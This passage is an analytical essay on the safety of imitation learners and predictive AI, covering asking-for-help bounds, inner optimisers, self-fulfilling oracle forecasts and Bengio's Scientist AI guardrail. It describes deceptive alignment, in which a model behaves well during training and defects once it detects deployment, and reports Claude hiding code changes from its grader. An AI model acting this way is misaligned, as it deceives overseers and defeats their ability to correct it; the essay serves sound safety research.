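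Disasters that take many steps are harder to bound, because a factor of 1 + θ can enter at every step. Let d be the probability of such an event within t steps when the demonstrator acts throughout, and p its probability under the imitator while the true policy stays plausible. The main theorem is equivalent to

d ≥ p × exp(−(t²s / p)^(1/3))

So p must approach zero as d does, but the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. With the toy example's settings, the theorem gives no information about an event unless d is below roughly e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), which is far smaller than one in a million. The imitator did much better in the simulations than the theorem guarantees, and for disasters that a single action can cause, the inequality above is far more useful than the theorem.

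The method is also hard to apply to real systems. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that the true policy often won't be on any list a computer can handle, and they have no general advice on choosing α. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, who recommend the same imitator as a basis for safer reinforcement learning, say that nobody yet knows how to approximate it tractably. Training several models and asking for help when they disagree might be a start, but they hesitate to endorse that where catastrophe is possible, since all the models could make the same mistake.

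Asking a mentor for help does not always work, even in principle. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour comes from a class of policies that is learnable in the usual sense, the paper gives an algorithm whose rate of asking and shortfall relative to the mentor both approach zero over long periods.

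### Human vices

All these guarantees are relative to the demonstrator. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) states explicitly that the agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 each day has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 days without one, and an agent with the same chance meets the standard.

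People also lie, steal and seize power, and a faithful imitator will do these things about as often as its demonstrators would. Designers can choose the demonstrators, and in his 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen suggests recording households of happy people who sincerely try to follow instructions. That should help with ordinary dishonesty, but it helps less with situations that the households never face. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, comparing a human to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests on only a narrow range of inputs. A conscientious office worker's record is little evidence of how that person would handle absolute power or the discovery of being a computer program.

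Cohen replied to similar worries in the comments by asking what the real people would do if someone called them in to choose. Cohen doubts that well-adjusted people would do something that led to everyone dying, however strange the circumstances. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about extinction, but it does not rule out a good deal of lesser harm. Societies have long experience of restraining dishonest people through audits, courts and elections, but those institutions deal with people who work at human speed and cannot be copied.

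### Many fast copies

*Just Imitate Humans?* proposes making very many imitations of humans and running them much faster than human thought. Cohen hoped that the imitations could monitor computers, hack, make money and manage one another well enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. A workforce that could police the whole world would have nearly the control that, according to premise 1, no human has ever had. One commenter asked whether some of the managers might come to want to reshape the world according to their own values.

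Running many copies of a person changes the risk, even if each copy is perfect. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing something disastrous, and a company runs 10,000 perfect copies at 50 times human speed. The copies then do 500,000 years of work each calendar year. If their choices are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in that year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^500,000, or about 39 percent. But copies of one person would share the same blind spots and respond similarly to the same message, so their failures would be correlated, which makes some years safer and others much worse. The copies might all go along with a bad plan that at least one of 10,000 different employees would probably object to.

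The theorem about asking is also harder to apply to many fast imitators. It compares one imitator with one demonstrator in the same position, but the world responds differently to many fast copies than to one person. The demonstrator also has to keep up with the copies' questions. A commenter on Cohen's post pointed out that real people could not review everything a fast imitation had seen. Cohen agreed, gave up the idea that the imitations could learn new skills from textbooks, and suggested that people might review only the last hundred or so events before choosing.

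In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Cole Wyeth accepts that the model must keep acting as the person it imitates would, even in new circumstances and over long runs. Wyeth calls this really hard and thinks achieving it would more or less solve alignment, but considers it more tractable than solving all of decision theory. A sufficiently faithful model of a trusted researcher could run faster as computers improve. The benefit is clearest for a single researcher whose work other people can check.

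### What the demonstrations leave open

Suppose that support staff always pass refund requests above $500 to a manager, and that in the training data business customers made all of these requests and none of the smaller ones. An imitator could learn "pass on large requests" or "pass on requests from businesses". Both rules fit every example, but they give different results when a private customer asks for $600, and the data doesn't show which is right.

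David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, raised a more worrying version of this problem. Some human actions might fit both "pursue this goal as a human would" and "pursue this goal optimally", and the optimal rule may be simpler. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to explain the whole dataset, and that "people act like people, except in a few contexts where they plan optimally" is a more complicated rule than "people always act like people". They add that no human has ever planned so thoroughly as to take over the world just to be sure of succeeding. Krueger replies, in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, that a neural network might learn planning in general first and human limits later, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter's answer is convincing for a fully trained predictor, but Krueger's concern is about a network that is still being trained.

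Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that more data cannot remove the ambiguity entirely. For any rule the demonstrator might be following, there is a second rule that matches it until some event that has never happened before, then departs from it. Both rules predict every past action equally well, so no amount of past data can distinguish them. If the departure takes 20 extra bits to describe, and each bit halves a rule's prior weight, the second rule keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight however many demonstrations the imitator sees. Developers of self-driving cars have found that new kinds of events keep happening.

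Designers who use imitation learning don't have to write a score, but their dataset is still a specification. They choose whom to record, in which situations and for how long, and the system's behaviour in other situations depends on what those choices happened to leave out. On learning values from behaviour, Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that the record looks the same whether a person chose an option out of deep commitment, on a whim or because they misunderstood the question. Spizzirri objects mainly to specifications that stop updating once the system is in use.

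An imitator that asks avoids part of this problem. In the refund example, both rules stay plausible until a private customer requests $600. The rules then disagree, so the imitator asks the staff. With α as small as in the travel agency example, even a rule with a millionth of the leading rule's weight can trigger a question. The staff can easily answer the question about the $600 refund, but they would have more trouble if the request came from another company's AI agent and nobody had yet decided whether such an agent can accept a refund on a customer's behalf.

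## Whether a goal can form inside a system trained only to predict

However many demonstrations an imitator learns from, it could match all of them and still act differently from the demonstrator in a new kind of situation. If the difference is an accident, such as a wrongly refused refund, people can usually notice and correct it. It would be much worse if the system acted differently because it was pursuing a goal of its own. Several writers on AI safety have argued that this could happen even if training only scores predictions for accuracy.

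Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave this worry its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training fits this definition because it searches for network parameters that score well on the training objective. If the resulting network also runs such a search, it is an *inner optimiser* (their term is "mesa-optimizer").

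Nothing guarantees that the two objectives match. Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, so any internal process can survive if it produces good enough outputs on the training data. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, so it earns the same reward whether it is seeking the door or seeking something red. In a maze with a blue door and some other red object, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red object instead of the door.

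"Trained only to predict" therefore describes how a system was scored in training and doesn't specify how it works. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argues that at any level where a language model is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next sensory input, and people have many goals.

### When search pays

Simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a network that learns the game has no use for an internal search. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when search becomes worthwhile. Let P be the amount of optimisation that training can supply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. The network faces N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. Training can spend its bits on ready-made habits, which it has to divide among the N situations, or it can spend f(x)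 of them on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training can supply P = 1,000 bits of optimization, and building a search that adds x bits in every situation uses f(x) = 10x of them. The remaining bits are split evenly among the kinds of situation the network faces. With 5 kinds, the total for each situation is 200 − x bits, so the best network doesn't search at all. With 20 kinds, the total is 50 + x/2, so the best network uses all 1,000 bits for search and gets 100 bits per situation instead of 50.

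Text written by people is about as varied as training data can be. People plan, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting them may require "a process similar to human judgment, complete with internal motives". Limits on computing time instead favor habits, which are quicker than search. A language model uses a fixed number of layers to produce each token, but it can write down intermediate steps and read them back.

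A good enough predictor of people therefore probably does some searching. The harm would come from a search that serves some goal beyond the prediction, not from searching itself, which a route planner also does.

### Planning in the service of prediction

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals. It would need them to decide how to think: what information to acquire, how to distil it, and which of the possible answers to choose. People overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though it involves turning one's head to look at a watch.

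Cohen and Hutter restate the argument to cover imitators. They argue that a good predictor has to choose where to direct its attention, and that those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals, they say, are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity, so the part of the system that allocates attention will try to gain that control.

They reply that the allocator would need to model its choices as affecting the outside world. Its choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out, and a model of this calculation alone explains everything the allocator has observed. A second model, in which the choices change the state of a computer on Earth and, through it, other things, explains the same observations but must also specify how every possible choice, including those never made, would alter the computer. Both models can include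 a detailed picture of the Earth, since the allocator is helping to predict people who live there, but only the second connects that picture to the allocator's choices.

This reply works well against an allocator whose task ends with each prediction. Yudkowsky's original argument concerned a system that, unlike a network with fixed training data, gathers its own information and rewrites its own code. Both activities have effects that outlast a single answer.

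In 2023 Yudkowsky posted a shorter argument on Twitter, which Cohen and Hutter also discuss. He wrote that if a system can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning, then somewhere inside it is "the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". The fear is that the system will use this ability to pursue its own goals.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, from which it returns a plan. Suppose an imitator is predicting how a factory manager would get computers made, using email and a bank account. Its planning routine returns a list of emails and payments, but nobody sends them. The routine could act on the world by itself only if its available actions were writing values into the memory of the computer it runs on, and simulating a manager never requires that.

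The reply is right about a predictor unconnected to anything, but companies connect language models to email accounts, and then the plan gets carried out. Cohen and Hutter can still argue that it will be the kind of plan a human would make, fairly good and a bit lazy, rather than one that uses every available resource. Their reply then depends on the network having learned human planning, including its limits, rather than a more general way of planning.

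### Simple rules that plan too well

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a network that imitates human decisions should learn something close to the planning process behind them, but that we shouldn't expect an exact copy. For example, a person might plan only a certain number of steps ahead, while the network's version has no such limit.

The version without the limit may also be simpler. Cohen and Hutter's point about explaining the whole dataset applies here too, and they add that if a small edit to a rule would improve the predictions, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that edit.

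Whether training teaches a planner when to stop depends on the data. Suppose support staff give up on any ticket after an hour. A planner without that limit would keep working on hard tickets all day, so if the records include hard tickets, it predicts them badly and training adds the limit. If every ticket in the records took ten minutes, planners with and without the limit give the same outputs, and training has nothing to correct. Human writing is full of people who give up, go home or settle for something adequate, so a model of broad human text should learn these limits. We can be less confident that a robot will learn them if it has seen only short demonstrations of skilled work. Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters, and noted that mistakes in imitating a person may be relatively harmless.

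Paul Christiano's 2016 argument also relies on simplicity. He imagines an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, a weighting known as the Solomonoff prior. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, many of those programs contain agents with preferences, who have a motive to influence the predictions. A few simple rules, like those of Conway's Game of Life, can generate a rich world, and intelligent beings might evolve in one. They might guess that someone elsewhere is using such a predictor and broadcast sequences that match the data it sees. After matching the record of human behaviour for years, they would depart from it at a moment that served their interests, and the predictor would repeat the error.

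Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to pick out our world, and a location in it, from all the worlds worth influencing. Specifying that choice takes as much information inside their program as anywhere else. So the predictor should give more weight to a program that samples directly from the important and exploitable worlds, without any beings. If the beings add 30 bits to the description, their program gets about a billionth as much weight.

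The beings may not add bits, because defining "important and exploitable" directly might take a long program, whereas beings in a simple universe could work out the definition for themselves. Nobody in this dispute has counted the bits. The question hardly matters for current systems, because no trained network could run the history of a civilisation to predict a word. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI that people will actually build. The imitator that asks its demonstrator questions also has a defence, because a malicious hypothesis can make it ask needless questions but can't make it act while the true policy stays plausible.

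The scenario of an imitator that continues a tale about a superintelligence comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, and it needs no hidden planner. The imitator comes to treat its own recent output as the AI's origin story. Cohen and Hutter say this would be an odd inference, since people wrote the imitator's training text, and that someone would have to set up the story on purpose. Their answer was stronger when people wrote nearly all training text. Developers now also train on trillions of tokens that models wrote.

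### Pretending until training ends

Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which an inner optimiser behaves well during training because it would otherwise lose its objective. In their example, an inner optimiser on a small grid is trained to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective with reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the other three.

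Three conditions have to hold:

1. The optimiser's objective extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, so the argument about imitators is only an analogy. The first condition looks especially hard for an imitator to meet. Hubinger and colleagues say that the most likely source of such an objective is a training setup that calls for one, such as one where actions in one episode have lasting effects on later ones. In ordinary imitation learning, the network's output on one example does not affect which example comes next, so training does not reward looking ahead. People do have long-range goals, however, and a network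 that predicts them has to represent those goals somehow. If an inner optimiser did form in an imitator, it might well have a goal learned from people.

### What it could know about itself

Cohen and Hutter also dispute the second condition. They doubt that an inner optimiser would come to believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training change its parameters, or that its outputs afterwards affect the world. It could treat its surroundings as a calculation that ends when it produces the answer. It wouldn't need a view about what "it" is, since existing planning programs work without one.

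This was easier to accept when the imitator was an abstract learner that could find out about its situation only by observing its own effects. Language models can read about theirs, because their training text includes explanations of gradient descent, descriptions of safety tests and accounts of models that cheated. Supervised fine-tuning then commonly teaches them to describe themselves as AI systems trained by a particular company. Models now show knowledge of their own training and testing, and some use it. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude hid code changes from the system grading it.

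Models like Claude have been trained with reinforcement learning, so their behaviour doesn't show what training on prediction alone would produce. Cohen and Hutter can also appeal to their distinction between knowing about the world and modelling one's own choices as affecting it. A model could describe language models accurately without ever using that description to select an output.

Cohen and Hutter's appeal to simplicity is much weaker than it was. The network has already learned what language models are and how developers train them, because predicting text about them requires those facts. An inner optimiser would have to add a link between those facts and its own choices. As they argue, that link adds some complexity, but little compared with everything else in the network. A better objection is that training by imitation does little to favour developing the link into a system for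 pursuing goals.

The third condition adds little protection once the second holds. Hubinger and colleagues list many differences between training and use that an advanced system might detect, such as longer running times, larger memories or the factors of a number that nobody could have factored during training. An optimiser that couldn't tell the difference might still gamble by misbehaving at random.

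### Whether training would wear it away

Cohen and Hutter's other reply to the deceptive alignment argument is that the optimiser would do nothing useful during training, whatever it believes. To pass as an imitator, the network must contain some part that works out what a human would do. During training, the optimiser only approves this part's output. "A rock could do that," they write. Training should therefore replace the optimiser with a constant "yes", or reuse its parameters for something helpful, such as spotting exceptional cases.

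They don't think the optimiser could prevent this. It can essentially only approve or not approve, which gives it far too little control to cancel an adjustment spread over a great many parameters. Hubinger and colleagues had raised the possibility that an optimiser might make itself brittle, so that any change to its objective would damage performance. They also expected the objective of a fully deceptive optimiser to "crystallise", because once the objective stops affecting the outputs, training puts little pressure on it to change.

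A small calculation helps to compare the two views. Let g be the weight that the optimiser gives to the imitation and 1 − g the weight it gives to its own preferred output. Let I and O be the probabilities that these assign to what the demonstrator actually did. The network as a whole gives that action the probability

q = gI + (1 − g)O

Suppose a parameter z sets the weight g = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a common choice in neural networks, and O is zero. Then the slope of log q with respect to z, which determines how strongly training changes z, is 1 − g. The slope is 0.1 at g = 0.9 and 0.0001 at g = 0.9999.

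Cohen and Hutter are right that the push towards imitation never quite reaches zero, but it weakens as the optimiser becomes more reliable, much as Hubinger and colleagues expected. Cohen and Hutter's case then rests mainly on competition for parameters, which is reasonable. *K2-Horizon*'s largest model was pretrained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so parameters that do nothing for prediction should have plenty of other uses.

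Cohen and Hutter call this argument less than conclusive because it depends on the network's design. If the network reuses weights in several places or feeds results back into the calculation, the optimiser and the imitating part may overlap. Today's language models do both in a sense, since they apply the same weights at every position in a text and take their own output as input for generating what comes next.

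Cohen and Hutter compare a system with complete overlap to a network that learns to name both the subject of an image and the artist of a recording. If its trainers stop supplying recordings, it gradually gets worse at recognising artists, because its parameters specialise in images. Parameters that serve both the optimiser and the imitation should likewise specialise in imitation.

The comparison fails in an important way, because recognising musicians is little help with images, but planning helps to predict people who plan. Training on human text would therefore preserve most of what the optimiser needs, including its planning ability and its knowledge of the world. It would gradually remove only what imitation never uses, which is the separate goal and the readiness to stop imitating. Losing those would be enough to make the system safe, and long training by imitation alone would probably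 remove them or keep them from forming. But they could be a small part of the optimiser, so later training that rewards results might need to add little to complete it.

### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text can take more ability than writing it. This challenges the simple safety argument for imitators, which assumes that a good imitation of people has roughly human abilities. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers with their two prime factors. Whoever wrote the line "8051, 83, 97" only had to multiply 83 by 97, but a model has to factor 8051 to predict the line from left to right. Similarly, a model predicting the results section of a paper has to anticipate what the experimenters learned by doing the experiment, and predicting which mistake a person will make can take more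 skill than making it.

Yudkowsky claimed that training keeps favouring better prediction even after the model is as capable as the people who wrote the text. He didn't claim that GPT-4, then the leading model, could do all this. Commenters mostly accepted his claim but objected to the title because it goes from a claim about the training task to one about the trained system. One also said the comparison between predicting text and "being an actual human" was an invalid step in the argument. Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading, that human ability is not enough to do the prediction task perfectly.

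On that reading he is right, and this limits one argument in favour of imitators, which is that they copy people's limitations along with their habits. The argument holds when the data record people's decisions as they make them, as with a driver's steering. It holds less well for finished text, which may have taken its author days to write and may contain facts that nobody could have predicted, so predicting it perfectly would require abilities people lack, such as factoring large numbers.

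Greater ability doesn't imply a hidden goal. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing someone less clever than herself, which suggests a second mind behind the performance. Steven Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 2* that this picture comes from human prediction, where a person expects something and then separately decides what to do about it. Pretraining has no separate decision, because a network that learns the next letter is "a" also learns to output "a". Byrnes grants that models don't always generalise as people would, and that much of their training text, such as fiction and data dumps, isn't a straightforward record of human behaviour.

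Byrnes's reply removes the actress's decision about whether to perform, but it doesn't show what kind of calculation produces the "a". A network that turns its predictions directly into outputs could still use an internal search to make those predictions, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues raised.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that systems trained to imitate people aren't ruthless by default, because the people they copy aren't, but that they can't get far beyond what people already know. Byrnes expects the danger to come from the further learning needed to do that. In the comments, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find new sciences. Byrnes argues that some process in the box must have judged new ideas by their results to decide which to keep, and that the influence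 of the original human text would have faded as it did so. A commenter objects that good imitations of people would invent things the way people do, with their social instincts intact. If Byrnes is right, a system could start as a safe imitator and acquire dangerous goals later, even if nobody made a mistake in the original training.

### Looking for a goal

An optimiser that behaves perfectly until training ends will also pass any test it mistakes for training. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that there was no precise general definition of an optimiser, and that researchers understood the insides of networks too poorly to tell whether a given model was one. They expected that producing an inner optimiser with the methods of the time would require an artificial setup designed for the purpose.

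Most models in use today are poor test cases because they have been through reinforcement learning, so a hidden goal in one of them wouldn't show that prediction had produced it. A cleaner experiment would be to take a model that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on human text, convince it that training was over, and check whether it began to pursue a consistent goal that its demonstrators did not. Research on emergent misalignment in 2025 found that supervised fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can make a model misbehave much more widely. This isn't evidence of a hidden goal, because a model that misbehaves openly isn't waiting for training to end.

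## Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Even a predictor with no goal of its own changes the world when people act on its predictions. AI safety researchers have long considered building an *oracle*, a system that answers questions and leaves all action to people. For example, if firms trust an oracle that forecasts a recession, they will stop hiring, and the forecast becomes one of the recession's causes. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this problem to a debate that ran from the 1920s to the 1950s over whether anyone can predict social events in public at all.

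### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a shaky bank will fail this month. If depositors stay calm, the bank has a 5 percent chance of failing. If they read a figure above 20 percent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 percent. The last column gives the oracle's average score, where each score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

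| Published forecast | Depositors | Chance of failure | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stay | 5% | −0.20 |
| 50% | Run | 99% | −0.69 |
| 99% | Run | 99% | −0.06 |

Forecasts of 5 percent and 99 percent both become accurate once published. The 99 percent forecast scores better because it causes a bank run, which makes the outcome nearly certain. If developers tested several oracles on real banks and kept the one with the best record, they would tend to keep one that starts bank runs.

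*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a model predicts that share prices will fall, its users sell, and prices fall. They point out that when a model is trained only on historical records, its own predictions never affected those records, so training neither rewards nor penalises it for taking their influence into account. Whether it does so when predicting the future depends on how it generalises. They worry that it might search for forecasts that come true and settle on very predictable worlds, noting that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". Readers can't be relied on to resist a bad forecast, since each depositor who sees a forecast of 99 percent is better off withdrawing.

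One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the bank example, the prediction is then 5 percent. Hubinger and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about this remedy. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, perhaps that a hostile AI has already taken over. Users could commit in advance to ignoring the answer if a random number generator produces a certain number, and then ask about that case, but the model might infer that somebody had tampered with the generator. Other AI systems may also predict the model's answer and act on their predictions, even if nobody reads it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users would probably have to ask about worlds without powerful AI, or only about the past.

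Heitzig objects that the question is about the wrong world, because whoever asks it will read the answer. Suppose a town puts out sandbags only when the forecast chance of flood damage is above 30 percent, and that sandbags cut the chance from 60 percent to 10. An oracle that assumes nobody will read its forecast will answer 60 percent. That is a useful warning, but it is wrong if the town acts on it. No other single number would be accurate either, because any forecast above 30 percent lowers the chance to 10 percent, and any other forecast leaves it at 60.

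Heitzig prefers to ask the oracle what will happen once people have read its answer, and to deal with the cases where several answers would prove correct. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. If the oracle announced 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, their reaction would make that number correct, so picking one amounts to a decision about her company. Heitzig's oracle instead reports the smallest set of probabilities that includes every probability that could result from the reader acting on any part of the set, and no others. If the startup's chance is 0.4 when the oracle gives no answer, this set covers 0.1 to about 0.26, with a few scattered values up to 0.4. A variant that has to include every self-fulfilling value covers everything from 0.1 to 0.9. Reporting a set removes the oracle's choice between answers, but gives the founder little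 information about her chances.

### From "X" to "someone claimed X"

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). Its main project is the *Scientist AI*, a predictor meant to have no preference about the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and argues that it is safe.

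The paper rejects training on human approval because it selects answers for their effect on the person judging them. It also rejects imitation, because a system that learns to continue people's writing may pick up their drives, including self-preservation. Michael Cohen, one of the paper's authors, has also argued jointly with Hutter that imitation probably won't cause human extinction. The two positions are compatible because that argument covers only extinction.

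The first step, which Bengio and colleagues call *contextualisation*, is to rewrite every record in the training data in one of two forms. The factual form is for direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain time. For example, a website's claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Greetings and expressions of taste, which are neither true nor false, also become communication acts.

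The two forms let users ask two different questions. Suppose a predictor starts by giving a new drug a 30 percent chance of working. The maker then claims on its website that the drug works, which it would do with probability 0.95 if the drug worked and 0.90 if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises only to 31 percent. Next, an independent laboratory reports that the drug works, which it would do with probability 0.8 if the drug worked and 0.1 if it didn't, and the chance rises to 78 percent. A user who asks whether the maker's website says the drug works should get a nearly certain yes, while a user who asks whether the drug works should get 78 percent. An imitator continuing the website's text would write that the drug works.

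"The drug works" is a hidden variable here, because no record in the data states it as fact. A second trained component, the *Explainer*, generates hidden statements that might account for the data. Whenever a source asserts something, the Explainer must include the assertion's truth as one of the possible causes. Bengio explained in a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that data in the factual form would otherwise be scarce. The rule makes the Predictor estimate whether each claim is true, as well as whether somebody made it. When a user asks a question, the Explainer can generate several sets of relevant statements, such as sketches of a proof. The Predictor estimates how probable the statements are, and the system averages the results. Users can read the statements to see what the answer is based on.

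The target of training is the *Bayesian posterior*,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where y is the statement in question, x is the context and Dₙ is the rewritten dataset. P₀ is the prior, which gives some weight to every causal model of the world before any data come in, and more weight to models with shorter descriptions. A neural network, the *Predictor*, learns to approximate Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the prior, the model class and the data, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

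### Training that ignores what answers cause

Training must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, if developers have two saved versions of the network, they may not keep the one that made fewer errors after release, because its forecasts might have caused the outcomes they predicted. Later observations can go into the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. Companies would find this rule hard to follow, because keeping the version that customers liked best also selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

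The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. In the bank example, a user can ask how likely failure is if the system publishes 5 percent, and how likely if it publishes 99 percent. The scaffold, which is ordinary program code, then chooses what to release by auditable criteria that people have written. One criterion is to prefer the forecast with less predicted harm, here 5 percent. If no forecast would come true, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. For the flood, that is about 31 percent, just high enough for people to put out sandbags. Heitzig offers the set-valued answer as another criterion, which leaves nothing to discretion.

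Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a symmetry. A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if its answers stay the same when futures that the prior does not distinguish are swapped. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance of going up equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Any forecast in this range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting a 75 percent chance of "up" whenever it is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above. The symmetry rules this out because a forecast of "up, 75 percent" at 5 requires "down, 75 percent" at −5, where the steering rule also needs "up, 75 percent".

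Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that always steers the number towards zero passes the test. How much protection the symmetry gives depends on how many such swaps exist for the outcome, which they don't analyse. They don't expect a half-trained network to satisfy the symmetry, because its errors will be lopsided, so they ask only that the training process treat mirror-image predictors alike.

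### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), compared with giving no answer. Suppose the harm has a 1 in 100,000 chance if the system gives no answer and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it releases one. The difference in log-odds is 4.6, so with a threshold of 1 the system withholds the answer. If the release only doubled the odds, the difference would be 0.7 and the system would release the answer.

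People have to choose the harm and the threshold. The comparison also assumes that silence is the cautious option, which may be false when a doctor needs a reply during an operation. Small increases can add up. If the threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 answers adds 0.09, every answer passes, but together they could add 9, multiplying the odds of harm by about 8,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate limit on the whole series of answers, and they leave how to enforce it to future work.

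The same check can vet the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. LawZero emphasises this monitoring role. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's research director Iulian Serban calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced models.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

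The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor that underrates harm disables its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit that the designers set. Their central theorem is

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms use *loss bands*, which group all possible Predictors so that those in each band have about the same training error. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised, before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the fraction of dangerous Predictors within a band.

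Suppose, using invented numbers, that at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training can enrich this fraction at most 1,000-fold. Then the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁹ × 10³ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If training could enrich the fraction a billion-fold, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative.

The proof is short. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so if no band's probability exceeds C_bad × R_shell, the average can't either. The safety case therefore depends almost entirely on how large C_bad and R_shell are.

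They argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1 percent of Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio makes a similar estimate for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, a random player wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

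Bengio and colleagues say that the chatbot figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence matters because one fault could cause all 10,000 errors. If one network in a million contained a routine that rated every chatbot reply as harmless, the fraction would be close to one in a million. Their design partly guards against this by requiring a share of the training questions to be about harm. A crude fault would then raise the training error and put the network in a worse band, but a fault that affects only the kinds of question missing from training would not.

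The Go example also shows why C_bad matters more than rarity. Winning strategies are as rare as Bengio says, yet Go programs find them routinely because training rewards wins. Good predictors are also very rare among random networks, and the project depends on training to find one. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never rewards danger the way Go training rewards wins, so any enrichment would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something that training does favour. I find this the most persuasive part of their case. But training does favour accuracy, and an accurate model of people includes a model of how they plan and deceive, so withholding reward for danger doesn't rule out such a link.

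The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by the actual facts. If the data contain no evidence that a compound is toxic, even a perfectly honest Predictor will approve it and still count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues further assume that nobody has tampered with the prior or the dataset, and that the ideal posterior, with its guardrail, would itself stay within the limit. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several Predictors.

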